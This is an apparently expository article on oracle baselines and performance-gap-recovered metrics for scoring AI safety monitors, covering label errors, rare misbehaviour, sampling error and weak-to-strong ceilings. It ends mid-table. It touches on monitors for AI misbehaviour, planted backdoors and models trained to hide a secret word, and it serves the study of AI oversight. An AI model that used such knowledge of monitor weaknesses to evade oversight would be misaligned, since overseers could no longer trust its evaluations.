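# Oracle baselines in AI safety evaluation when the ground truth is uncertain

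## What an oracle baseline is and how a gap to it is measured

An oracle baseline is the score a system would get if it had the right answers. AI safety researchers use it as the top of the scale for grading a method. Suppose a team has built a monitor, which reads an AI model's outputs, reasoning or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it runs) and flags misbehaviour. The team runs it on 1,000 transcripts that people have labelled "clean" or "bad", and 82% of its verdicts match the labels. A weak baseline monitor matches 60%, and a perfect monitor, the oracle baseline, would match 100%. The team therefore reports that its monitor recovers 55% of the gap between the weak baseline and the oracle.

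The labels are the oracle in this case. An oracle is whatever the evaluators treat as knowing the right answers, which may be a set of labels, a planted fact, a reference circuit or a trusted model. The ceiling is the score they assign to the oracle, or to a system that has the oracle's answers, and it marks the top of the scale: 100. The floor is the baseline score at the bottom: 60. The gap to the ceiling is the ceiling minus the method's own score, here 18 points. The 55% comes from dividing the monitor's gain over the floor by the whole distance from floor to ceiling:

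PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (82 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 22/40 = 0.55

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for experiments at OpenAI in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. A value of 0 means that the method does no better than the floor, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. They measured their ceiling by training and testing another model, but the perfect monitor's 100 is just the maximum the metric allows. When the ceiling is set this way instead of measured, the fraction is called headroom closed, which is the correct term for the 55%.

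The PGR can be below 0 or above 1. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a student model that scored 62.22% when its weak supervisor scored 64.91% and the ceiling was 89.91%, which gives a PGR of −10.76%. Gains of very different sizes can also produce similar PGRs. On a set of science questions with a ceiling of 93.40%, one of the paper's students scored 77.90%, 13.2 points above its supervisor's 64.70%. Another student, with a better supervisor, scored 88.10%, 4.3 points above the supervisor's 83.80%. Their PGRs are 45.99% and 44.79%.

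When the floor and ceiling are close together, a small change in either can change the PGR a lot. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a floor of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6% on 500 maths problems. With that gap, one more correct answer raises a student's accuracy by 0.2 points and its PGR by 2.4 points. On a larger set, the floor was 9.34% and the ceiling was 20.12%. A student that scored 15.5% on both sets would have a PGR of 50% on the smaller one and 57% on the larger one.

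### Why a raw score is not enough

How much a score of 82 could be improved depends on the best attainable score. If that is 83, only 1 point is left to gain, compared with 18 if it is 100.

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, faced this problem with programs that decide which meaning a word has in a given sentence. One published program got 70% on the word "interest". Was that good or bad? Researchers could not even agree on whether "interest" was an easy word or a hard one. So the three set bounds. Their floor was a program that ignores the context and always picks a word's most common sense, which averaged 75% on ambiguous words. Their ceiling was the rate at which human judges agree with one another, on the reasoning that disagreement among the judges limits how well anyone can measure a program.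 (Whether it also limits how good a program can be is a separate matter.)

Gale and his two colleagues first took their ceiling from an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences on filing cards by the sense of a noun and agreed only 68% of the time. That ceiling was seven points below the 75% floor, so the scale was useless for measuring a program. The three therefore changed the task. Five judges looked at 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and said whether a word had the same sense in both. They sided with the majority 96.8% of the time, or 99.1% without the one judge who often dissented. This gave Gale and his colleagues what they called "dynamic range" between floor and ceiling. But the new task was much easier, as they admitted, and the 75% floor still came from the old one.

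### Which score goes into the fraction

Evaluators can compute the same fraction from several different scores, and the choice changes the answer. Say that the 1,000 transcripts contain 500 bad ones and 500 clean ones, and that the monitor's verdicts fall like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (500) | 400 | 100 |
| Clean (500) | 80 | 420 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right (820 of 1,000, or 82%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it clears (420 of 500, or 84%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (400 of 480, or 83%).

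Many monitors output a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the score above which a transcript is flagged. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. EleutherAI, a research group, computes PGR from this area instead of from accuracy.

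Outside the laboratory, probably fewer than half of all transcripts are bad. As a condition becomes rarer, sensitivity and specificity generally stay the same but precision changes, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains for medical tests. With 10 bad transcripts in 1,000, the unchanged monitor catches 8 and raises about 158 false alarms, so its precision falls from 83% to 5%. Its accuracy rises to 84%, but a monitor that never flags anything now gets 99%. If that score is the floor, the headroom closed is (84 − 99) / (100 − 99), or −1,500%.

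One remedy is to multiply sensitivity by specificity, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does to score how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. A monitor that never flags then gets 0, and the monitor in the table gets 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. If the weak baseline has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, it gets 0.36, and the headroom closed is (0.672 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 49%, compared with 55% when measured by accuracy.

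### The answers and the system that uses them

Researchers use "oracle" both for the source of the right answers and for a system that has access to them. *FinExam-10K*, a finance benchmark by Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), contains both. Four reviewers with finance qualifications checked the first, an answer key to 10,198 exam questions. The team also computed an "oracle ceiling" by using the key to choose between a model's answers with and without extra retrieved material. This added 7.25 points in one set-up and 7.46 in another. A selector without the key gained 0.39 points on the held-out test questions. From here on, "oracle" means the source, and "ceiling" means the score of a system that has its answers.

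Even with a flawless answer key, the measured ceiling can be too high. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies models that answer each science problem many times and take a majority vote. An imaginary selector that knows the best number of attempts for each problem would beat a single attempt by 14 points for one model and 17 for another. But the same attempts determine both the best number and its score, so some of the measured gain is luck. After a correction for this, the possible gain is more likely 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

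A ceiling can also be lower than the oracle because the system has less information. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the oracle is a monitor that sees a model's final output, and the ceiling is the best possible monitor that sees only the reasoning before it. The reasoning monitor has to average over all the outputs the model might produce. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much information the output adds about the right verdict, beyond what is in the prompt and the reasoning.

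The terms "activation oracle" and "oracle AI" don't refer to oracle baselines. An activation oracle, as in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is a language model that answers questions about a model's activations. An oracle AI, as in *Thinking inside the box*, is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

### Where ceilings come from

The simplest ceiling is the metric's maximum. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They set the top of every benchmark at 1 and combined the benchmarks for each kind with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve on at least one benchmark scores 0 for that kind. This ceiling doesn't require training a comparison model, but it doesn't show whether a score of 1 is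 attainable.

Sometimes it provably isn't. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors that read a single exchange and must decide whether the reply leaks another customer's data. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and Xu gives its limit for any such monitor:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV is the total variation distance between clean and leaking exchanges. It is 0 when they look alike and 1 when they never overlap. If a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, TV is 0 and the limit is 50%. A monitor that scores 50% is then doing as well as possible, though it would seem to fail completely if the ceiling were taken to be 100%.

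At the other end, where the leak is blatant, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program that knew the valid values for each field scored 100%. Nine older language models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. Here the shortfall is due to the models themselves. When Xu told them what to check, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap between their unaided score and 100%. Measured from chance instead, 83.8% is 68% of the way to 100%.

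A ceiling that takes more resources to obtain comes from a model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their strong model on the true answers and treated its score as a measure of everything the model knows. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this kind of ceiling in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they reported that a team of AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two human researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The 0.97 means that the agents' student model nearly matched a student trained on correct labels, but it doesn't measure how many questions the latter gets wrong. A method can also exceed such a ceiling, because the ceiling is itself a measurement. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best method beat its ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on data like its training data.

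Researchers can also train a known answer into a model. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), they trained a model to play Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. Because they chose the word, they can check how often a tool for reading the model's activations finds it, with a ceiling of 100%.

The last source is an expert's reference answer, such as the finance answer key. In interpretability, the study of how models work inside, the reference answer is a reference circuit, which is the set of components and connections that experts take to be the true mechanism behind some behaviour. An automated circuit-search method gets a high score if it finds the same parts.

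### How an oracle can be uncertain

The monitor scores 18 points below its ceiling because its verdict differs from the label on 180 transcripts. Some of these differences may not be the monitor's mistakes, because an oracle can be imperfect in four ways.

- Its answer can be wrong. Two AI judges (language models that grade or label) certified all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark as sound, and a simple statistical test then found a bias that sank three of the findings.
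- Its answers can be partial. A list of ten planted backdoors omits a flaw that the model picked up by accident, and an auditor who finds the flaw gets a false alarm for it.
- Its answer can be contested. Jorgensen's nine readers agreed on word senses 68% of the time, and no answer key would have satisfied them all.
- Its answer can be non-unique. Two different circuits may reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, and the reference lists only one.

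There may also be no oracle. Burns and colleagues could score against true labels because they chose tasks that people can already check. They point out that nobody will have true labels for work that humans can't evaluate.

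## How errors in the labels change scores, ceilings and gaps

If 5% of a yes-or-no answer key is wrong, a perfect monitor scores 95% against it. A monitor that is right 60% of the time loses only about one point, because some of its mistakes match the key's. A coin flip still scores 50% on average, and a model that has learned the key's mistakes can score higher than it would against a correct key. Label errors therefore shift the floor, the method and the ceiling by different amounts, which changes the gaps between them.

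### How often labels are wrong

An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Are we done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025), cited in *Jais 3* (2026), estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. The audit in *Jais 3* removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%) from 15 benchmark sets, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2%. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports 221 wrong answers among 4,308 (5.1%). Of these, 134 came from a set of 1,000 web questions, where many answers were vague or out of date, and one came from a set of 1,000 reasoning puzzles.

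Benchmarks for safety-relevant judgement have similar rates of label error. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and looked for items on which stronger models match the reference answer less often than weaker ones. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could test (5%), and a GPT-5.4 judge classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or having no single best answer. They flagged between 4% and 7% of items in the safety subsets, and 32% in the worst subset overall, a set of hard chat questions. Its template pairs a terse correct reply with a detailed reply that contains a planted error, and the detail missing from the terse reply can matter more than the error.

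For human preferences, the measured error rate depends heavily on the checker. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between two chatbot replies, and flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these as errors, but it also found fault with 18.4% of pairs picked at random. When two other models repeated the check, all three agreed on only 38 errors.

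Most audits save money by reviewing only the items that a statistical filter flags or that strong models get wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used such a filter on ten test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. For the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure was 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the ImageNet photographs that the filter had passed and found problems with 16% of their labels, more than half of which were for photographs that showed several objects. That puts the total for ImageNet closer to 20%. An audit that reviews only the items models get wrong also can't find a wrong label if every model gives that same wrong answer.

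### Errors that fall at random

Say that a method is right on a share *a* of the items, that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. With yes-or-no labels, the method matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With a label error rate of 10%, this gives:

| | True accuracy | Accuracy against the labels |
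|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Method | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The method raises the true score from 0.60 to 0.80, which closes half of the gap to a perfect score, (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60). Measured against the flawed labels, the scores are 0.58 and 0.74. If the evaluators leave the ceiling at 1, they get (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 38%. If they lower it to 0.90, the score a perfect predictor would get on the same labels, they get (0.74 − 0.58)/(0.90 − 0.58), or 50%, the correct figure.

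The error cancels in the second case because the same straight-line formula changes all three scores. Subtracting one score from another removes the added *e*, and the division removes the factor 1 − 2*e*. The error doesn't cancel in the gap in points. The method is actually 20 points below the ceiling, but it appears to be 16 points below the perfect predictor's score and 26 points below 1.

With the ceiling fixed at 1, the distortion grows as the floor *f* rises:

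observed headroom closed = true headroom closed × (1 − f)(1 − 2e) / [(1 − f)(1 − 2e) + e]

Suppose the floor is right 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect method then scores 0.90 against the labels, the floor scores 0.82, and the perfect method appears to have closed 44% of the headroom. A method could raise that figure only by learning to reproduce the wrong labels.

This happens to published benchmarks, especially hard ones. Their builders often select items that existing models fail, and models also fail mislabelled items. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reproduced this kind of selection on ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels. These figures imply that a mislabelled photograph was about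 12 times as likely to be selected as a correctly labelled one. An evaluator who builds a hard test set from transcripts that current monitors misjudge is selecting items in the same way.

ImageNet-Hard is a real benchmark built in this way, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that the key had no correct answer for 32% of those images, so a classifier that names only objects actually in the picture can score at most 68% on them. The best of 103 models scored 62.5%, which is 37.5 points below 100% but only 5.5 points below that limit. The 62.5% also included credit for wrong answers. When Guo kept only the images with a valid answer and accepted only objects that were actually there, 13% of the model's answers that had been marked correct no longer counted.

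The cancellation needs several things to hold:

- The floor, the method and the ceiling have to face the same label error rate, most simply by running on the same items.
- The labels' mistakes have to be unrelated to the mistakes of all three. If labellers and weak models stumble over the same difficult items, the floor looks better than it is.
- Labellers have to mislabel bad and clean transcripts at the same rate. Otherwise accuracy against the labels depends on which kind of transcript a method gets right, as well as on how many.
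- Fewer than half of the labels can be wrong. At exactly half, 1 − 2e is zero and every method scores 0.50.

For multiple-choice questions with *c* possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, Toner and Storkey (2024) show in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that the shrinking factor is 1 − ce/(c − 1). With 10% errors, the factor is 0.87 for four options, compared with 0.80 for two, because a wrong answer matches a wrong label less often. They also checked the formula on handwritten digits with 36% of the labels randomised, and the classifier's observed scores lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

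### Errors that the ceiling model learns

People rarely make mistakes at random. Suppose the labellers of 100 transcripts tend to pass any transcript that ends with a tidy summary, and this habit makes 10 of their labels wrong. A ceiling model trained on labels from the same people learns the habit, while a student trained some other way doesn't.

| | Right on the 10 mislabelled transcripts | Right on the other 90 | True accuracy | Accuracy against the labels |
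|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 6 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Student | 10 | 85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Ceiling model | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The observed PGR is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1.00 − 0.58), or 0.64. The true PGR is (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 1.17. Someone who saw only the observed PGR would conclude that the student still has about a third of the gap to close, when it's already better than the ceiling model.

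A slightly more general formula covers both this case and random errors. If *s* is the share of items on which the method and the label are both wrong, then

observed accuracy = a − e + 2s

When the errors are unrelated, s is e(1 − a), and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Here the ceiling model has s = 0.10, so its observed accuracy is 10 points above its true accuracy, while the student has s = 0 and its observed accuracy is 10 points below. If the student had also learned the habit, and still got 85 of the other 90 right, its observed PGR would be 0.88 and its true PGR 0.83. The two PGR values would be close even though the student and the ceiling model would both be passing bad transcripts because of tidy summaries.

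The more consistent the labellers' mistakes are, the more of them a ceiling model learns. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a wrong or unsure label on 11.8% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned document pages that models sort by type. Many of the errors follow a convention, so a model trained on the labels reproduces them with high confidence. A standard error-detection method that relies on such a model estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6% and found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels.

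The errors in HH-RLHF seem to behave differently. Song and colleagues trained a model on all 160,490 valid training pairs and followed its progress on the pairs that their judge had called wrong. Even though these pairs were in the training data, the model agreed with the recorded choice on only 41% of them, compared with 71% for clean pairs. These labels contradicted those of similar pairs, so there was no habit to learn. A ceiling model trained on this kind of data would lose points to the label errors, much like any other model. (The judge is itself a language model, and it may share some preferences with the model in training.)

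A model that has never seen the labels can lose points for correct answers when the labels are wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests recent models on word senses with a corrected answer key. On the 211 items whose label changed, the new key turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong.

### Rare misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is likely to be rare in ordinary use, and when it is, a label error rate of about 1% can halve a perfect monitor's measured recall.

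Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The labellers recognise 90% of the bad ones and correctly pass 99% of the clean ones. So they mark 90 bad transcripts as bad, but they also mark 99 of the 9,900 clean ones as bad, which makes 189 in all. A perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 bad transcripts. Scored against the labels, it gets:

recall = 90/189 = 48%

precision = 90/100 = 90%

Its accuracy is 98.9%, so a report that gave only accuracy would hide the problem. A monitor that copied the labellers perfectly would score 100% on all three measures, even though 99 of its 189 flags would be false alarms.

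The recall figure depends on how rare misbehaviour is. With the same labellers, a perfect monitor gets these scores:

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 90.8% | 90% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Medical researchers know this pattern from testing new diagnostic methods against an imperfect older one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same trade: as a disease becomes more common, the error in measured sensitivity shrinks and the error in measured specificity grows. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formula for a test that isn't perfect, on the assumption that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently. For a monitor it comes to

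observed recall = w × true recall + (1 − w) × false alarm rate

where *w* is the share of "bad" labels that are right, here 90/189 or 0.48. When misbehaviour is rare, most of the "bad" labels can be mistakes, and the monitor loses recall for every one it correctly ignores.

The choice of ceiling matters even more here than it does for accuracy. Suppose a floor monitor catches 40% of the bad transcripts and a better one catches 80%, both with false alarms on 1% of the clean ones. The better monitor truly closes 67% of the headroom in recall. Against the labels, the two score 20% and 39%. With the ceiling at 100%, the better monitor appears to close 24% of the headroom. With the ceiling at the perfect monitor's 48%, the figure is 68%, which is nearly right. (It isn't exact because the perfect monitor also has fewer false alarms.)

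Balanced accuracy gives an exact result. If *v* is the share of "clean" labels that are right, and k = w + v − 1, then

observed balanced accuracy = k × true balanced accuracy + (1 − k)/2

This is also a straight line, so the label errors cancel out of the PGR as before, provided that the ceiling is the perfect monitor's score on the same labels. In the example, the PGR is 66% on both the true and the observed scores, even though the labellers miss 10% of bad transcripts and wrongly accuse only 1% of clean ones. With plain accuracy, those unequal error rates would have prevented the cancellation. The area under the ROC curve follows the same formula. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prefer these two measures to accuracy when labels are noisy or one class is rare, partly because the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones. *On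 Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces that result to work from 2015.

The protection ends when some transcripts are more confusing to label than others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best classifier for balanced accuracy on the noisy labels is then no longer the best on the true ones. To maximise balanced accuracy when 1% of transcripts are bad, a monitor should flag any transcript whose chance of being bad is above 1%. Suppose labellers never mislabel a clear transcript but mislabel 20% of the confusing ones. The equivalent threshold for the chance of being labelled bad is still 1% for clear transcripts but 20.6% for confusing ones, so setting the thresholds correctly requires knowing which transcripts confuse the labellers.

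Label errors also distort other summary measures. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated imperfect reference labels and found that recall and specificity then change with how common a class is. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the table of verdicts and labels into one score, was fairly high for a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss.

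Human expert performance is also a poor ceiling for rare cases, because precision falls as positives become rarer. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues calculate in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that if 1% of cases are positive, an expert who agrees with the majority of colleagues 90% of the time has an expected precision of 8%.

### Sampling error in the ratio

Even with perfect labels, a PGR comes from three measured scores, and each would change a little with a different sample of test items. Write the floor as *f*, the method as *m*, the ceiling as *c* and the PGR as *R*. The usual way to find the error of such a ratio is the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line close to the measured values. It starts from how much R changes when each score rises by one point:

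- m rises: R goes up by 1/(c − f)
- c rises: R goes down by R/(c − f)
- f rises: R goes down by (1 − R)/(c − f)

If the three scores vary independently, with standard errors σ, the variances add up:

Var(R) ≈ [σ_m² + R²σ_c² + (1 − R)²σ_f²] / (c − f)²

If the floor is 70, the method scores 73 and the ceiling is 74, the PGR is 3/4, or 0.75. If each of the three scores has a standard error of 1, the variance of the PGR is (1 + 0.5625 + 0.0625)/16, or about 0.10, and its standard error is 0.32. The 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 1.37, so it includes both a method that recovers little of the gap and one that scores well above the ceiling.

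Even that interval is too narrow, because it relies on a straight-line approximation to the ratio, which is poor when the gap between floor and ceiling is uncertain. Here the gap is 4 points with a standard error of 1.4. Fieller's method avoids the approximation by finding every ratio compatible with the three scores, and it gives an interval from 0.08 to 1.88. The upper end is high because the true gap might be much smaller than 4 points. If the interval for the gap includes zero, Fieller's method gives no finite interval, and it would be better not to report a PGR.

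Testing all three systems on the same items usually reduces the standard error, since an unusually hard sample lowers all of their scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.23. An evaluator with item-by-item results doesn't need to estimate the correlations. They can score m, c and f as 1 or 0 on each item, compute m − Rc − (1 − R)f for each, and divide the standard error of its average by the average of c − f.

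This check is worth doing for PGRs above 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports values between 120% and 127% in three of its four settings. The highest comes from the 500 maths problems described earlier (floor 11.4%, ceiling 19.6%), on which the student scored 21.8%. If we treat the scores as independent, this PGR of 1.27 has a standard error of about 0.36. The student beat the ceiling by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the result is consistent with a student that only equals its ceiling. The published figures are also the highest from runs with several filter settings, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

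Random label errors make the PGR estimate less precise. They don't change the expected PGR when the ceiling is measured on the same labels, but they shrink the gap between floor and ceiling while the sampling error of each score stays about the same. With 10% of labels wrong, the 4-point gap shrinks to 3.2 points, and the standard error of the PGR rises from 0.32 to 0.40. Reducing it to 0.32 again would take about 56% more test items.

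The formula also covers only the variation included in the three standard errors. If a team trains its ceiling model once, it can't tell from the test items how much a second training run would have differed.

### When the ranking of methods survives

Many readers of a benchmark care less about the size of a gap than about which method is best. From the formula for shared errors, the observed lead of method 1 over method 2 is

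observed lead = true lead + 2(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of items on which each method is wrong together with the label. The order reverses when the worse method shares enough of the labels' mistakes. In the earlier table, the ceiling model is truly 5 points behind the student but shares 10 points more of the labels' errors, so it appears to be 15 points ahead.

Since neither share can be larger than the label error rate e, an observed lead of more than 2e can't be false, except through sampling error. With 5% of labels wrong, that means a lead of more than 10 points. This standard is demanding, but it requires no assumption about which labels are wrong.

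Purely random label errors preserve the ranking of models on average at any error rate below one half. Toner and Storkey prove that only evenly spread random errors do this for every dataset and every set of models. To show how the ranking can change with other errors, they trained decision trees of increasing depth on data in which 42% of labels had been moved from one class to a particular other class. The depth that scored best on the noisy labels was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best available depth.

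Neural networks did much better on the same data, and the two accuracies peaked at almost the same point in training. Across ten noisy datasets and six training objectives, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training worked about as well as using clean labels in 93% of cases. Toner and Storkey say their theory doesn't explain this. Their experiments also compare successive versions of one network, which probably make similar mistakes, whereas two monitors with different designs may not.

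Correcting labels has mostly had little effect on model rankings on well-kept benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the order of 34 classifiers. Guo compared rankings on ImageNet-Hard before and after correction using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and got 0.90 and 0.93 in two versions of the test. Those values mean that about 4% to 5% of model pairs changed places. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places on the half of the benchmark with human corrections.

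The order changes far more on the mislabelled items alone. Of the 34 classifiers, NASNet-large was the best at matching the original labels on those photographs but came 29th on the corrected labels, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Some of this change is unavoidable, since a classifier that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. The corrections also came from the guesses of another network, ResNet-50, which crowd workers then approved. This may favour similar networks, but it doesn't explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 itself. The full test set has too few mislabelled photographs to affect the ranking, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to 9%.

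A reversal is most likely when one method has learned from the reference labels, or from data with the same mistakes, and its rival hasn't. Land and Bikel found a possible example among reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. On preference items that their method flagged as mislabelled, one highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the reference answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may overlap with the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel couldn't check because the developers haven't released the data. Land and Bikel suggest that developers who see such a pattern look for overlap before treating a leaderboard gain as progress.

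## Ceilings set by a model trained on correct labels

The practice of measuring a ceiling with a model trained on correct labels comes from weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues introduced these experiments because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than they are. A small model stands in for the people and a large model for the more capable AI. The experiments test how well the large model can learn a task from the small model's flawed labels.

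The procedure has three steps:

1. Create a weak supervisor. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the training data. The small model then labels the other half, making some mistakes. Its test score is the floor.
2. Train a strong student. They fine-tune a larger model on the small model's labels, without showing it the correct ones.
3. Train a ceiling model. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its test score is the ceiling.

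A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get the supervisor's score and a PGR of 0. To do better, it has to correctly answer some questions that its supervisor got wrong. It can do this because it is the larger model and already learned a lot about the task in its original training, so it mainly needs the weak labels to learn how to use that knowledge.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Their PGRs from 2023 varied widely by task:

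| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With an added technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks with yes-or-no answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Higher, especially for large students |
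| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

The technique for the language benchmarks rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. For chess, a chain of models of increasing size passed the supervision along. For the preference task, the student first trained on the text of the replies, without any preference labels. (The "correct" labels in that task are people's choices, which other people may dispute.)

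### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling is the score of a particular model after a particular kind of training, and other choices would have given a different score.

The ceiling depends on how the model is trained on the correct labels. On some of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations that leaves the model itself unchanged. With correct labels, fine-tuning averaged 82% and the probe 72%. If the floor were 62% and a student scored 72%, its PGR would be 100% with the probe as the ceiling and 50% with the fine-tuned model.

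The ceiling also depends on what the labels contain. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a ceiling of 80.36% on grade-school maths problems when the training data included worked solutions, and 30.93% when it included only the final answers.

A new training technique may also raise the ceiling. The extra training on reply text helped both students trained on weak preference labels and models trained on correct ones, so Burns and colleagues gave it to their ceiling model too. This makes the comparison fairer, but the floor also has to include any gain from the technique. Suppose the floor is 60, the student scores 62 and the ceiling is 80, for a PGR of 10%. If a technique adds 3 points to both the student and the ceiling while the floor stays at 60, the PGR rises to 5/23, or 22%, even though the student is still 18 points below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues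 therefore repeated the experiment with supervisors that had also received the extra training, and the PGR still improved.

Because each strong model has its own ceiling, a higher PGR can go with a lower accuracy. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two students:

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
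| Floor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 58% | 42% |

PGR is useful for judging how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, but it's a poor way to choose which model to use. Someone choosing by PGR would pick the smaller student, although the larger one gets more photographs right and even scores above the smaller one's ceiling.

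Finally, the ceiling changes from one training run to the next. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of reward models, trained each model three times with different random seeds. When the ceiling models were tested on the kind of data they had trained on, their scores had standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.77 points. Variation of that size matters little when the floor and ceiling are 20 points apart, but in four of the study's 12 settings they were less than 1 point apart. In the most extreme of these, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. The four students scored between 88.79% and 91.33%, so their PGRs ranged from about 1,000% to 4,200%.

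### What the supervisor knows and the ceiling model doesn't

A strong model trained on correct labels still gets some questions wrong, and its weak supervisor may get some of those right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much higher the ceiling would be if a student could combine the knowledge of both. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments, with these average results:

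| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Either the ceiling model or the supervisor is right | 89.2% |

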